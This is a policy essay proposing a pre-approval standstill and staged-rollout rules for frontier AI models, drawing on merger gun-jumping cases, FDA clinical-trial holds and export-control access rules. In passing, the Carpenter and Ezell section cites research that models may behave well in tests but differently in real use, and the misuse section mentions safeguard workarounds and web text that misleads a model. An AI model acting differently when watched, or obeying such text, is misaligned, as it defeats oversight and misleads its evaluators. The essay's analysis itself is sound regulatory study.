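In December 2014 Altice, a telecoms group based in the Netherlands, agreed to buy the operator PT Portugal from the Brazilian company Oi for €7.4 billion. Altice already owned two smaller Portuguese operators. In *Case M.7993* (2018), the European Commission fined Altice for gun-jumping, objecting to the rights Altice had under the purchase contract, the way it intervened in PT Portugal's business, and the information it received.

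The contract gave Altice vetoes over senior appointments, prices and many of PT Portugal's contracts until the deal closed. Buyers usually get some such rights, because a seller could otherwise run the business down before handing it over. Altice argued that it needed the vetoes to preserve the value of what it was buying. The Commission found that they covered ordinary business, and that the contract values that triggered them were low for a company with a turnover of €2.5 billion. In the European Commission's *Opinion of the Advisory Committee on Mergers* (2018), a committee of national authorities agreed that the contract went beyond what was needed to preserve the value of the business.

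Altice also used its influence in seven episodes described in the decision, including a mobile phone campaign, the choice of a network supplier and a video-on-demand contract. According to a briefing on JD Supra, a site that publishes law firms' articles, the EU's General Court agreed that Altice had intervened in day-to-day decisions and approved or rejected them.

Altice's managers also received commercially sensitive information, some of it in meetings that began before the company had notified the deal. According to another briefing on JD Supra, this information included cost strategies, profit margins and network expansion. The General Court treated these exchanges as further evidence of influence. Nobody had signed a non-disclosure agreement or set up a clean team for the due diligence, the buyer's inspection of the business before signing.

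The Court of Justice confirmed the violation on appeal in 2023. LexBlog's *European Court of Justice Confirms Altice's Gun-Jumping Violation* (2023) interprets the judgment to mean that the mere possibility of exercising decisive influence, for instance through veto rights, can be enough, even if the buyer never exercises it.

For AI, the nearest thing to a veto right is an account that lets someone use the model. If a standstill followed Altice, the developer would breach it by opening 5,000 staff accounts, even if nobody had logged in yet. A reviewer would therefore have to establish only who had access and for what purpose. Because the developer's own engineers can always run a model on the company's servers, the rule should apply only to access that the developer grants beyond the people who test and maintain the model.

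The dates in the case also support a ban that starts before notification. Altice signed the contract on 9 December 2014, notified the deal on 25 February 2015 and received the Commission's decision on 20 April. A ban that started only at notification would have missed 78 of the 132 days between signing and decision.

### Canon and the interim buyer

In 2016, Toshiba wanted to sell its medical equipment subsidiary to Canon and receive the money before its financial year ended in March. Merger reviews would have taken longer, so the companies split the sale into two steps. In the first, according to a briefing on JD Supra, Toshiba transferred the subsidiary's voting shares to a newly formed company and immediately received about $6.1 billion from Canon. In the second, Canon obtained the voting shares after the authorities had cleared the deal. According to *The General Court dismisses the action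 brought by Canon* (General Court of the European Union, 2022), the interim owner, MS Holding, was created specifically for this purpose.

Canon argued that the first step was only preparation, which is lawful under Ernst & Young, because someone else held the votes until clearance. The court rejected this argument in May 2022. Clifford Chance's *EU General Court Upholds Canon's Warehousing Fine* (2022) explains that the court held that implementation can cover any operation that contributes to a lasting change of control, even before the buyer has acquired control. Without the two-step structure, Toshiba could not have given up the subsidiary and irreversibly collected its payment by the end of March.

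In the Danish case, KPMG's Danish companies had left an alliance with a third party while the authority was still deciding, but the merger itself had not begun. Toshiba, however, had already given up the business under review before the Commission decided. If the Commission had then refused the deal, Toshiba would already have been paid, and somebody would have had to find another owner for the business.

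*EU General Court confirms EC decision fining Canon €28 million* (Jourdan, Czapracka et al., 2022) concludes that EU law does not allow such structures without an express derogation. This seems sensible. A seller that urgently needs money can explain this to the authority, which can then set conditions. The seller should not solve the problem on its own by using a specially created company.

An AI developer could similarly license the filed model to a new company, which would serve the 50 API customers during the review and hand over their contracts on day 61. If the standstill bound only "the developer", it might not cover the new company's service. A clause therefore has to treat linked steps as one act, whoever carries them out.

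### XCL and control of daily business

The American case with the clearest facts was settled in January 2025. XCL and Verdun, oil producers under common management, had agreed in July 2021 to buy another producer, EP Energy, for $1.4 billion. Oil & Gas Journal's *US FTC slaps fine on oil producers for gun-jumping deal* (2025) reports that, according to the Federal Trade Commission's complaint, EP almost immediately let the buyers control operations and decisions in significant parts of its daily business. Akerman's *FTC Imposes Record "Gun Jumping" Penalty For Illegal Pre-Merger Conduct* (2025) lists a halt to production, coordinated management decisions and exchanges of sensitive information.

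King & Spalding's *Record "Gun Jumping" Penalty Imposed by FTC* (2025) describes the violation as exercising "beneficial control" before the waiting period ended. The buyers paid half of the penalty and the seller, EP, paid the other half, so EP was liable for letting the buyers take control early. A drafter could likewise make a business customer liable for knowingly accepting early access to a model.

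Because the companies settled, no court decided exactly where their planning became control. There are also few comparable cases, as Baker McKenzie's *FTC Imposes First Gun-Jumping Penalty in 25 Years in a Record Amount* (2025) indicates, although the Justice Department had settled gun-jumping allegations against Legends Hospitality a few months earlier (Gibson Dunn, 2025). The European judgments are a firmer basis for a definition.

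Clifford Chance's *Federal Trade Commission Announces Record US$5.68 Million Fine for Gun-Jumping Violations* (2025) quotes the complaint's allegation that the buyers took over EP's "key ordinary-course functions". We can distinguish testing an AI model from using it in a similar way, by asking whether the company's ordinary work now depends on the model. For example, if engineers would miss their deadlines if the model were switched off, they are no longer just testing it.

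### What companies may do while they wait

Merger law allows a lot of preparation. Companies can plan how they will combine their offices and computer systems, provided they don't carry out the plan. The buyer can inspect the target's accounts and contracts. It can also protect the value of its purchase with narrow contract terms, such as a veto over unusually large new debts.

Sensitive information is harder to handle, because a buyer may need to know the target's prices to value the business, but could also use them to compete against it. The usual solution is a *clean team*, a small group, often of outside advisers, that sees the data and passes on only summaries. Its members make no business decisions in which they could use what they have learned.

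A developer could organise its testing in the same way. Named testers would see everything the model produces, including code valuable to the company. They could report faults to the engineers who fix the model, but could not pass the code to product teams or the worked solutions to the team that trains the successor. The arrangement would restrict outputs more than knowledge, because a tester who learns that the model is bad at chemistry will remember it, and a rule against that would be impossible to enforce.

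### A draft clause

The following text adapts the European test. It replaces the change of control with a model's move from use only in testing to use by people or software for other work.

> 1. A developer may not put a covered model into use, in whole or in part, before filing it for review or during the review period.
> 2. A developer puts a model into use when it gives any person or software access to the model or its outputs for a purpose that paragraph 4 does not allow. It does not matter how many users there are, who employs them, what they pay or whether they have used their access yet.
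> 3. Steps that depend on each other or belong to one plan count as one act, even if another company carries out some of them. A copy of the model, or a version the developer makes by training it further, counts as the same model.
> 4. The developer may test, repair and secure the model. It may also prepare servers, documents and contracts for release, if nobody gains access through them before approval. Only testers whom the developer has named to the reviewer may receive test outputs, and they may use them only for these purposes.
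> 5. On a reasoned request, the reviewer may permit a use that paragraph 1 forbids. It must weigh how waiting would affect the developer and others against the danger of early use, and may attach conditions.
> 6. A developer may ask the reviewer whether a planned act would breach paragraph 1, and may rely on the answer.

Paragraph 1 takes its timing from Article 7(1) and the words "in part" from the Court's reading of that article. Paragraph 2 draws on Altice for its point about unused access, and on Canon and recital 20 for its treatment of linked steps. Paragraph 5 follows Article 7(3). Paragraph 6 is based more loosely on recital 21 of the Merger Regulation, under which the Commission should assess certain contract restrictions on request when a case raises new questions and "genuine uncertainty".

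The second sentence of paragraph 3 has no counterpart in merger law. A developer can make a slightly different model in an afternoon by fine-tuning the filed one, and without this sentence it could claim that the new version was not under review. The sentence also has a drawback, because the developer will need to change the model to fix the faults the reviewer finds. The Merger Regulation lets companies modify a deal during review and the Commission clear the modified version. An AI reviewer would likewise need the power to clear a modified model.

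### The four acts under the clause

The release to 1% of users is clearly forbidden because it puts the model into partial use. API access for the 50 companies is also forbidden, unless they are actually acting as named testers. Whether the two internal acts are forbidden depends on which change the law reviews.

If the clause said "release" instead of "put into use", the Ernst & Young test would allow both coding by 5,000 employees and training data for a different model, because neither contributes to a release. Yet the training data may be the hardest of the four acts to undo. A court could apply the test correctly and still miss half of the problem because the legislature had named the wrong change.

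| Early use | If the law reviews release | If the law reviews use | Preparation that the draft clause allows |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (a) Coding by 5,000 staff | Allowed | Forbidden once staff have access | Named testers try the model on copies of real coding tasks and discard the code |
| (b) Training data for a successor | Allowed | Forbidden once the data is available for training | Testers check the quality of sample data, which stays out of the successor |
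| (c) API access for 50 companies | Forbidden | Forbidden | The developer signs contracts that start on approval |
| (d) Release to 1% of users | Forbidden | Forbidden | The developer installs the model on its servers and tests them with artificial traffic |

The developer may again say that its 5,000 programmers are only testing the model. Under the draft clause, this argument fails if their code goes into the company's products or if the developer has not named all 5,000 to the reviewer as testers. If the developer thinks testing on this scale is necessary, it can request a derogation and explain why.

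Forbidding all internal use is strict, and a legislature might reasonably prefer to exempt some of it. It should then state the exemption and its limits explicitly, so that nobody has to guess whether "release" was meant to cover the exempted use.

### A general test or a closed list

Some drafters would rather list the forbidden acts than use words like "use" and "contribute". A closed list might prohibit opening an API to customers, adding the model to a public app, and giving staff access for product work. Developers would know which acts were forbidden, and a reviewer could check compliance item by item.

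Such a list is easy to get around. Suppose the 50 companies email their tasks to the developer, whose employees run the model and email the answers back. No customer has API access and the model is in no public app, yet the companies get most of what they wanted. A legislature could add this method to the list the following year, but developers would have found another by then. The general test already prohibits the arrangement, because the companies receive the model's outputs for their own business.

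The general test is harder on a developer that is trying to comply. Ernst & Young eventually won, but the Court of Justice ruled more than four years after the merger agreement. A frontier model may be out of date within a year, so a developer cannot wait for a court to decide whether a step is lawful. It may give up harmless preparation to be safe. Large developers can also afford better advice on a vague rule than small ones.

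A general test combined with a list of examples works better than either alone. The Merger Regulation defines control in general terms and then gives examples, introduced by "in particular". An AI law could keep the general test and add a short list of acts that always breach it, such as opening a public service. A second list could name acts that never breach it, such as testing by a limited number of named people. Paragraph 6 of the draft would deal with acts on neither list. It would be fair to reserve the heaviest penalties for acts on the first list and for developers that went ahead after the reviewer had told them not to.

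### Where the comparison with mergers fails

A merger has a closing date, when two separately owned companies come under common ownership. Gun-jumping cases can be difficult, but judges at least know what the completed change looks like and can ask whether part of it happened early.

An AI model has no such date. A developer might have 10 testers on day 0, 100 on day 20, 1,000 on day 40 and 5,000 on day 60. At first they work only on invented problems, then they try a few real ones, and eventually they keep the code that works. The model does not visibly pass from testing into use on any single day. Under a strict reading, the draft clause applies from the first useful line of code that somebody keeps, which is clear but may be too severe. If the clause is read loosely, it might not apply until most of the company depends on the model.

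In a merger, the seller still owns the business until closing and has its own reasons to keep the buyer out, although EP Energy did not do so. In an AI company, the testers, the product teams and the people training the successor may all report to the same chief executive. A clean team made up only of employees therefore protects less well than it would in a merger, and a reviewer might insist that some testers come from outside the company.

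The reviews also differ in purpose. In Ernst & Young, the Court of Justice could set market effects aside because the standstill protects the review of a change in control. An AI review is mostly about effects, which depend on what the model can do, which systems it can reach and how many people use it. A workable clause therefore needs limits on the number of testers, the length of testing and the model's permissions, and merger law provides no figures for any of these.

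## Limiting a staged rollout as clinical trials limit exposure

Drug law has numerical benchmarks for staged exposure that merger law lacks. In the United States, a company can give an unapproved drug to a few dozen people, then a few hundred, then a few thousand, under a plan that the FDA has had a chance to stop. A developer that wants to release its model to 1% of its 500 million users during the review is making a similar request. Under the draft clause, it would need the reviewer's permission, and the reviewer would have to decide how many users to allow, for how long, and what should end the release early.

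### Small groups first, and no selling

A new drug's *sponsor*, the company behind it, first files an *investigational new drug application* containing the plan for the first trial, results from animal or laboratory studies, and details of how the sponsor makes the drug. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Investigational New Drug Application* rules, the application takes effect 30 days after the FDA receives it, unless the FDA orders a clinical hold or allows an earlier start. If the FDA does not respond within those 30 days, the trial may begin. However, emergency research on people who cannot consent, such as unconscious patients, needs the FDA's written authorisation.

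An investigational new drug application, once in effect, exempts the drug from the usual need for approval, but only for clinical investigations. The regulations define an experiment as any use of a drug except the use of a marketed drug in medical practice. A sponsor therefore can't hand out an unapproved drug and argue that it is neither testing the drug nor selling it. An AI rule could likewise make any release before approval illegal unless it follows a permitted plan.

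Trials of a new drug usually run in three phases, which can overlap. Phase 1 generally involves 20 to 80 people, and researchers look for side effects as they raise the dose. Phase 2 usually has no more than several hundred patients and tests whether the drug works. Phase 3 has several hundred to several thousand patients and measures the overall balance of benefit and risk.

The developer's proposed first step of 5 million people is about a thousand times the size of a large phase 3 trial. A chatbot is probably much less dangerous per user than an untested drug, so drug trial sizes don't apply directly to its rollout. The rollout can still follow the same sequence, with each expansion depending on results from a smaller group.

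Sponsors may not promote an investigational drug, distribute it commercially or test market it (sell it to part of the market to see how it does). They also may not prolong a trial once they have enough data to apply for approval. Sponsors need the FDA's written permission to charge participants. They must show, among other things, that they could not run the trial without charging because the drug is extraordinarily expensive, and they may recover only direct costs. The medical device rule, 21 CFR 812.7, also bans promotion and test marketing but lets the price cover research and development.

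These bans address an old trick, used with thalidomide, of building a market for a drug by giving samples to a thousand doctors and calling it an experiment. Releasing an AI model to 5 million people, with a launch event and a monthly fee, would build a market in the same way, even if the release were called a test.

*Expanded access* lets patients who cannot join a trial get an experimental treatment outside it. They must have a serious or life-threatening disease and no satisfactory alternative, the likely benefit must justify the risk, and providing the treatment must not interfere with the trials. The AI equivalent would be an early user with an urgent problem that no approved model can solve.

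Harm outside a clinical trial can still affect the trial. RAPS, a professional society for people who work in regulation, describes how the FDA partly halted a trial of a CytRx drug after the death of a patient who had received it outside the trial, through compassionate use. Some companies refuse compassionate use because of this risk. But a reviewer of a staged AI rollout should count every serious event, however the user got access to the model.

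### Holding a trial, in whole or in part

When the FDA places a clinical hold on an ongoing trial, no new patients may start the drug, and existing patients should stop taking it unless the FDA lets them continue for their own safety.

The FDA can put a phase 1 trial on hold if people would face an unreasonable and significant risk, if the investigators are unqualified, if the information given to them is misleading, or if the application contains too little information to assess the risk. This last ground may be the most useful for AI. A reviewer would often be unable to prove within 60 days that a model was dangerous, but could easily point out that the developer had not tested what happens when the model gets access to a user's email.

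Unless patients face immediate and serious danger, the FDA tries to resolve a problem with the sponsor before ordering a hold. It can order the hold by telephone and has up to 30 days to explain it in writing. Once the sponsor has answered every point, the FDA has another 30 days to respond. If it misses that deadline, the trial still may not resume, even though a new trial may start without an FDA response. An AI rule should copy this distinction, because a hold means someone has found a specific problem, and a busy reviewer's failure to answer doesn't resolve it.

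A hold can cover only part of the work. An FDA procedures manual also allows the agency to replace a full hold with a partial one, so that trials go ahead under specific restrictions. *Palovarotene for patients with multiple hereditary exostosis* describes a partial hold from December 2019, when the FDA halted use of the drug palovarotene in patients under 14 because studies of another bone disease showed signs that children's growth plates were closing too early. The exostosis trial stopped all recruitment and dosing, but patients were asked to keep coming to their scheduled visits.

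A reviewer of an AI system could similarly suspend a model's use by children, or its ability to make payments, and let the rest of the stage continue. A developer that withdraws a model from its early users should also keep asking them about problems, as trials do through follow-up visits, because some harm appears only later.

### How often the FDA orders holds

Most trials start on time. In fiscal year 2013, the FDA's drug centre received 1,410 first-time applications and put 125 of them, or 8.9%, on hold within 30 days. Problems with the clinical plan contributed to 67 of these holds, product quality to 60 and animal studies to 39, with some overlap. In 62 of the 67 cases with a faulty clinical plan, the problem was missing safeguards, such as criteria for stopping treatment, rather than harm already seen in people. The FDA lifted 64 of the 125 holds within a year, after a median of 111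 days.

Figures for cancer drugs are similar. Awesome Capital's repost of a Medscape article, *Is the FDA Pressing Pause on More Cancer Trials?* (2024), cites an FDA analysis of 956 products with applications from 2014 to 2017. The FDA put 75 on hold, two thirds of them before phase 1 began. *An Analysis of Pharmaceutical Quality Deficiencies Responsible for Clinical Holds*, by Chatterjee, Yang and colleagues, examines 147 commercial and 211 research applications on hold between June 2016 and June 2021 but gives no overall hold rate.

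Recent totals are harder to interpret. According to Awesome Capital, The Wall Street Journal counted 747 holds in 2022, up from an average of 664 a year over the previous five. Pink Sheet's *US FDA Tweaks IND Clinical Hold Policy As Number Of Holds Rises* gives 380 at the drug centre in fiscal 2022, a 12-year high, and 70 for gene and cell therapies in calendar 2022. These don't add up to the Journal's total, so the counts probably cover different products or kinds of hold.

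One reason for the confusion is that the FDA does not have to announce holds. Researchers found public reports of only 33 holds on cell and gene therapies from 2020 to 2022, fewer than half of Pink Sheet's figure for 2022 alone. The 33 lasted 6.2 months on average, but that average is weak evidence about the holds nobody announced. In 2017 a former FDA deputy commissioner, Joshua Sharfstein, and colleagues proposed that the agency publish its reasons within 10 days of imposing or lifting a hold. An AI reviewer should follow this practice from the start, because other developers may have models with the same fault.

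For AI, the reasons matter more than the rate. Some drug sponsors still file plans without proper stopping criteria despite decades of guidance, and the first AI developers to file comparable plans will probably do worse.

### The London trial that dosed six men too quickly

On 13 March 2006 a London clinic gave an antibody called TGN1412 to six healthy men, the first people to receive it. The dose was one five-hundredth of an amount that monkeys had tolerated. The clinic started the infusions about ten minutes apart. The men began to fall ill roughly an hour after their infusions, and by the time the first showed symptoms, the clinic had already dosed all six. All of them went into intensive care with multiple organ failure. They survived, though one lost parts of his fingers and toes.

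The trial was tiny, so a limit on numbers would not have helped. If the clinic had treated one man and waited a day, it would probably have injured one person instead of six. A British expert group recommended this kind of spacing later that year, and European regulators now expect it in most first trials in people. Similarly, the FDA's *IND Application Procedures* gives the example of putting a trial on hold because everyone would be dosed at the same time with a drug that could cause an unpredictable acute reaction.

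Opening a model to 5 million people at once would repeat the mistake on a larger scale, because a harm could reach all of them before anyone noticed it. The wait between groups should depend on how long the harm takes to appear. If an agent deletes a user's files, the user will notice within hours, so a wait of a few days is useful. A security hole in code that the model wrote may stay hidden for months, longer than any wait that fits inside a 60-day review.

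### What a stage without accidents can show

If each user independently has the same chance p of a serious event during the stage, the chance that n users all avoid one is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with seeing no serious events. For large n, this rate is very close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*, and 3/n is the upper 95% confidence bound on the rate.

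For a phase 1 trial with 80 people and no serious reaction, the bound is nearly 4%. With 3,000 people in phase 3 it falls to 1 in 1,000, which is why rare side effects often become known only after a drug goes on sale. An AI stage can be much larger:

| Users with no serious event | Upper bound on the rate | Events at that rate among 500 million users |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 1 in 333 | 1.5 million |
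| 100,000 | 1 in 33,333 | 15,000 |
| 5 million | 1 in 1.67 million | 300 |

With a thousand users, the developer can find a fault that affects one person in a hundred, but a clean result is almost no evidence about rare harm. With 100,000 users, it can detect most problems that would soon be obvious after a full release. With five million, it can rule out quite rare events, which is the best argument for the developer's plan.

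A staged rollout should start with only about as many users as it needs to reveal a problem. If an event affects a fraction p of users, a stage needs about 3/p users to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one event, and it will produce about three events on average. If the true rate is 1 in 1,000, a group of 3,000 is enough. Releasing the model to 5 million people at once would cause about 5,000 events, nearly all of them unnecessary for finding the problem.

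The figures in the table also depend on the developer hearing about every serious event. If it hears about only one in ten, the bound rises from 3/n to 30/n, and 5 million users provide no more reassurance than 500,000 would with perfect reporting. Drug trials examine their participants regularly, but a chatbot user who acts on bad medical advice may never connect it with the illness that follows, let alone tell the company.

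These rates also apply only to a period as long as the stage, so a week without incidents doesn't establish that the model is safe to use for a year.

### Misuse and failures that users share

The rule of three fails for deliberate misuse because attackers are not a random sample of users. Suppose that 50 of the 500 million users would use the model for a serious attack if they could. A random 1% of users has a 61% chance of including none of them (0.99^50), and a random 100,000 users has about a 99% chance. In that case, a stage with no serious attacks would show only that none of the 50 had access yet.

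Even this calculation overstates what a staged rollout can show about misuse, because an attacker in the sample can wait until the full release to act. Once someone publishes a way around the safeguards, thousands of others can copy it, so the rate measured during the stage no longer applies. Evidence about misuse has to come from experts who try, before the public gets the model, to make it do dangerous things.

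Users of the same model also share its faults. A drug can harm many people for the same reason, but their bodies differ and they take it at different times. Five million people may be using identical weights when a faulty update arrives or a popular website starts to carry text that misleads the model. For a failure that would affect everyone on the same day, a 60-day stage provides 60 observations, however many people take part. If no such failure occurs during the stage, the rule of three gives an upper bound on its frequency of 3/60, or one day in 20.

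A cap on users still limits how many people a shared failure can hurt, but it can't show that such failures are rare.

### Real-world testing under the EU AI Act

The closest thing to a clinical trial in AI law is testing in real-world conditions under Articles 60 and 61 of the EU AI Act. It covers the uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as ranking job applicants. Like an investigational drug application, it creates an exemption. If the provider meets the conditions, the test does not count as placing the system on the market or putting it into service.

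The provider must send a testing plan to the market surveillance authority and register the test. If the authority doesn't answer within 30 days, the test counts as approved, unless national law doesn't recognise tacit approval, in which case the provider must wait for an authorisation. The test may last only as long as necessary, up to six months. The provider can extend it once, for up to six more months, if it notifies the authority in advance and explains why.

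Participants must give informed consent. Before agreeing, they must learn what the test is for, how long it will last, and how they can ask for the system's output to be reversed or disregarded. They can leave at any time without giving a reason. Some law enforcement tests don't require consent where asking for it would defeat the purpose, but these tests must not negatively affect the people involved.

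It must also be possible to reverse and disregard the system's predictions, recommendations and decisions. This requirement is easier to meet for a hiring tool, since an employer can reconsider an application, than for an agent that has already sent an email. The provider must report any serious incident and immediately reduce the risk or, failing that, suspend or end the test. The authority can make unannounced inspections.

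Under the Act's original timetable, both articles apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing the main high-risk duties. Its proposal did not change the date for these two articles, but it would have extended Article 60 to AI in certain regulated products. Drafters can find the final scope in the amended text.

The developer in the running case could not use this procedure for a general chatbot, which is not on the high-risk list. Releasing it to EU users would count as placing the model on the market, with the duties that follow. The Act therefore has a testing procedure for a tool that ranks 200 job applicants, but none for a new general-purpose model with millions of users. Article 60 also sets no maximum number of participants, so a drafter who adapted it for frontier models would need to add one.

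### Carpenter and Ezell's objections

Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist who has written a history of drug regulation at the FDA, is sceptical about copying that system for AI. In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) argue that approval works for drugs because of conditions that frontier AI may not meet. They add that these conditions could develop later and that their argument does not prove that approval could not work for AI.

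One objection is that an AI model, unlike a molecule, can change. Regulators can combine the experiences of thousands of patients because they all took the same drug. When developers or customers fine-tune a model or connect it to new tools, it may be unclear whether earlier results still apply. A staged rollout partly avoids this problem because the model stays on the developer's servers, and the developer can keep one version and one set of tools for the whole stage. If the developer changes the model every week, however, an eight-week stage tests eight different versions for a week each.

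Carpenter and Ezell's most serious objection is that nobody has a complete list of what a frontier model might do, whereas drug reviewers know to look for liver damage and have good statistics on it. Testers mostly look for dangers they can imagine. Carpenter and Ezell compare this to the financial stress tests before 2008, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. They also cite research suggesting that training might lead advanced models to behave well in tests and differently in real use.

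For ordinary failures, this is partly an argument for a stage, since real users will do things that no tester thought of. A stage can also provide the large samples that Carpenter and Ezell find missing in AI evaluation. But I think they are right about catastrophic risks, because a reviewer can't wait for a catastrophe to happen before estimating how likely one is. A stage without a catastrophe isn't much evidence of safety either, for the reasons that apply to misuse and shared failures.

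Carpenter and Ezell also doubt that regulators could observe what developers do. Even drug companies often fail to carry out promised studies. Five years after drugs were approved in 2008, their makers had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments to further studies. Banks are easier to watch, partly because US agencies employ more than 60,000 bank examiners. AI has no comparable group of examiners, and a company might not report a new model at all.

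A stage is easier to supervise than development because the developer has already identified itself and the model by filing. The developer also needs permission to continue, so the reviewer can demand a report before the next step, whereas a drug company that already has approval has less reason to hurry. The objection remains strong for developers that never file or are in other countries. Carpenter and Ezell suggest that the computing needed for large training runs could help regulators find them, but finding developers is a different task from running a stage.

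Carpenter and Ezell note that American drug regulation began in 1906 without the power to block most drugs before sale, and that regulators learned over decades what to test and how. AI rules could develop in a similar way, although they warn that the worst harms might come before regulators learn how to prevent them. Small, well-documented stages would give reviewers some of this experience with less risk of harm than full releases.

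### Conditions for a lawful stage

The following text would set limits on any release that the reviewer permits under paragraph 5 of the draft clause:

The developer must file a plan that names the model version, the number of users at each step, the dates, the harms it will look for and the events that will pause the release. Before each increase in users, the developer must wait long enough for those harms to appear and must report its results to the reviewer. If one of the listed events occurs, the developer must pause the release at once and tell the reviewer within 24 hours, and the release may resume only with the reviewer's written permission. Users must agree to take part and may leave at any time, and the model may not take actions for them that they cannot undo. The developer may not advertise the release, charge more than the direct cost of running the model, or continue after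 the planned end date. If the developer changes the model, the reviewer decides which earlier results still count.

The 24-hour limit is stricter than drug law, which generally gives sponsors 15 days to report a serious and unexpected reaction, or seven days if the reaction is fatal or life-threatening. An AI developer can collect reports automatically, and a fault can reach many more people in a week.

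Asking for consent makes the sample less typical. People who volunteer for an unapproved model are likely to know more about AI than the average user, and may be better at spotting its mistakes. The developer should invite a random selection of users in several languages and report how many refused. Consent also doesn't protect people who never agreed to take part, such as somebody falsely accused in a message the model wrote, which is another reason to keep the groups small.

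In the running case, the reviewer might take 30 days to examine the plan. The developer could then give the model to 1,000 users from day 31 to day 37, and to 100,000 from day 38 to day 60. The release to 5 million would have to wait for approval.

At the earlier illustrative rate of one serious failure per million person-days, this schedule of about 2.3 million person-days would cause 2.3 failures on average if it ran to the end, compared with 300 under the developer's original plan. The smaller release would still have a 90% chance of revealing at least one failure, and a developer that paused at the first one would usually hurt only one person.

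Pausing at the first failure can halt the rollout of an acceptable model. If the reviewer would accept one failure per 10 million person-days, a model with that rate would still have about a 21% chance of triggering a pause. That chance seems tolerable if the reviewer can investigate within days, but not if each pause lasts as long as the median hold of 111 days. For less serious harms, the plan could allow a few events before a pause.

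Spending half of the review on paperwork is a drawback, and the FDA is trying to reduce a similar delay. Until 30 October 2026, it accepted requests to join a pilot in which sponsors submit parts of an application as they finish them. Outside research institutions can help prepare these parts (FDA, 2026). Ropes & Gray's *HHS Operation TrialBlazer* (2026) explains that the 30-day review period still starts only when the application is complete, but the FDA hopes that seeing parts earlier will speed up decisions and make holds less likely.

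Much of the delay in drug trials lies outside those 30 days. *Operation TrialBlazer*, a US health department plan, estimates that ethics review, contract negotiations and other requirements can add up to 13 months. An AI developer could submit its consent form, list of harms and stopping rules while the model is still in training. The reviewer would then need only the final test results to decide whether the first 1,000 users could start, perhaps within a week of filing.

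If the stage ended with no serious failures, the upper bound on the rate of such failures would be about 1.3 per million person-days. With 500 million people using the model every day, that could still mean up to about 650 serious failures a day. The developer should therefore continue to expand in steps after approval, starting with the 5 million people it wanted to reach on day 0.

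## Deciding whose access counts, as export control does

A reviewer who allows 1,000 early users still has to decide who they may be and what counts as giving them access. US export control law has dealt with both questions for decades. In June 2026 the government issued an order under that law restricting two frontier models three days after their release. It withdrew the order within three weeks. The episode shows what can go wrong when an access rule suddenly applies to a working AI system.

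### What counts as a release

The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the US Commerce Department, controls exports of civilian items that could also have military uses. Whether a company needs a licence depends mainly on the item and the destination country. Releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States also counts as an export, known as a deemed export. A foreign person is, roughly, anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a US permanent resident. Under the Bureau's *§ 734.13 Export*, the destination is then the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency.

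"Technology" here means the information someone needs to develop, produce or use a product. Source code is the version of a program that programmers write and read. The rule leaves out object code, the version a computer runs.

Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.15 Release*, technology can be released when a foreign person's inspection of something reveals it, or when people exchange it in speech or writing. ETSU's *Deemed Exports*, the university's guidance for its staff, mentions laboratory tours, phone calls and shared computer files.

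Suppose a Chinese engineer works in an Ohio laboratory that makes controlled sensors, and a colleague explains the manufacturing process over lunch. Nothing has left the building, but the engineer could now repeat the process in China, so the company may have needed a licence for the conversation. The same is true if the engineer reads the instructions on a colleague's screen. A glance at the machine from across the room probably would not require a licence. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, BIS explained in 2016 that seeing an item briefly is not necessarily a release, and that "potential access" is not one either.

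The regulations also cover passwords and keys. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, anyone who hands over "access information", knowing that this will release controlled technology, needs the same permission as for handing over the technology itself. But being able to get at properly encrypted files does not count as a release. An AI developer that rents servers could likewise treat a contractor with the key to the encrypted weights as having usable access to the model, but not a cloud company that stores the weights without a key.

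### Research that companies intend to publish

Universities would struggle to function if every seminar needed an export licence, so the regulations exclude technology and software that arise from *fundamental research*. This is research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share, and for which they have accepted no proprietary or national security restrictions. A short delay to protect a patent does not end the exclusion, but the controls can apply again once an institution or company decides to keep the results to itself.

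This test is easier to check than the EU AI Act's exclusion for research, because it depends on whether the researchers are free to publish. A developer that keeps its methods secret could not call 5,000 programmers' daily work fundamental research. The export-control exclusion does not cover controlled technology released to researchers for use in their research. A team could publish a paper about a model's faults without a licence and still need one to give a foreign colleague the controlled software the team studied.

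A standstill should not copy the related exclusion for published material. Export controls generally do not apply to unclassified software that anyone can already obtain without restriction, which makes sense because a licence cannot keep public information inside a country. Under an AI standstill, the same exclusion would let a developer escape the rule by publishing the weights, the only early release that nobody can reverse.

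### Technology control plans

Companies usually comply through a *technology control plan*. The plan lists the controlled items and the people who may see them, and describes the locks, network permissions and training that keep everyone else out. A company that is unsure whether it needs a licence can ask BIS for an advisory opinion.

BIS's regulations set out such a plan in detail for foreign companies that lawfully hold American technology and employ people from third countries. Among other conditions, the company must screen employees for "substantive contacts" with countries under a US arms embargo, have them sign non-disclosure agreements, keep the screening records for at least five years, and show the plan and the records to BIS on request. An AI developer's list of named testers could work similarly, with the reviewer in BIS's place.

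An access plan can fail even if everyone on the access list meets its citizenship or residency requirement. The Pentagon required people who handled its sensitive data to be US citizens or permanent residents. Microsoft nevertheless used engineers in China and elsewhere, supervised by American "digital escorts", to maintain the Pentagon's cloud systems for nearly a decade. Dudley and Burke (2025), in *Trump Signs Defense Bill Prohibiting China-Based Engineers in Pentagon IT Work*, describe the escort programme as a work-around to the citizenship requirement. Top Pentagon officials said they had not known about the programme until journalists reported it, and Congress then banned the practice.

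The same could happen during an AI review. Suppose the developer names 40 testers, and its other 4,960 programmers send them coding tasks all day. Only the testers use the model, but the whole company benefits from it. A control plan therefore has to record where requests come from and where answers go.

### Why remote use was not an export

Cloud computing lets someone in another country use a program that never leaves an American server. In January 2009, answering a request from the previous October, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2009) said that providing such computing power was not an export, because the provider sends the user no goods, software or technology. The provider therefore did not have to ask about the customer's nationality. If the customer exported the results of the computation, the provider was not normally the exporter.

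The opinion had two limits. Sending controlled software or a non-public manual to a customer could still be an export. An American provider also could not offer even an uncontrolled service if it knew the service would directly assist certain missile, chemical or biological weapons work. Knowing included being aware of a high probability that it would.

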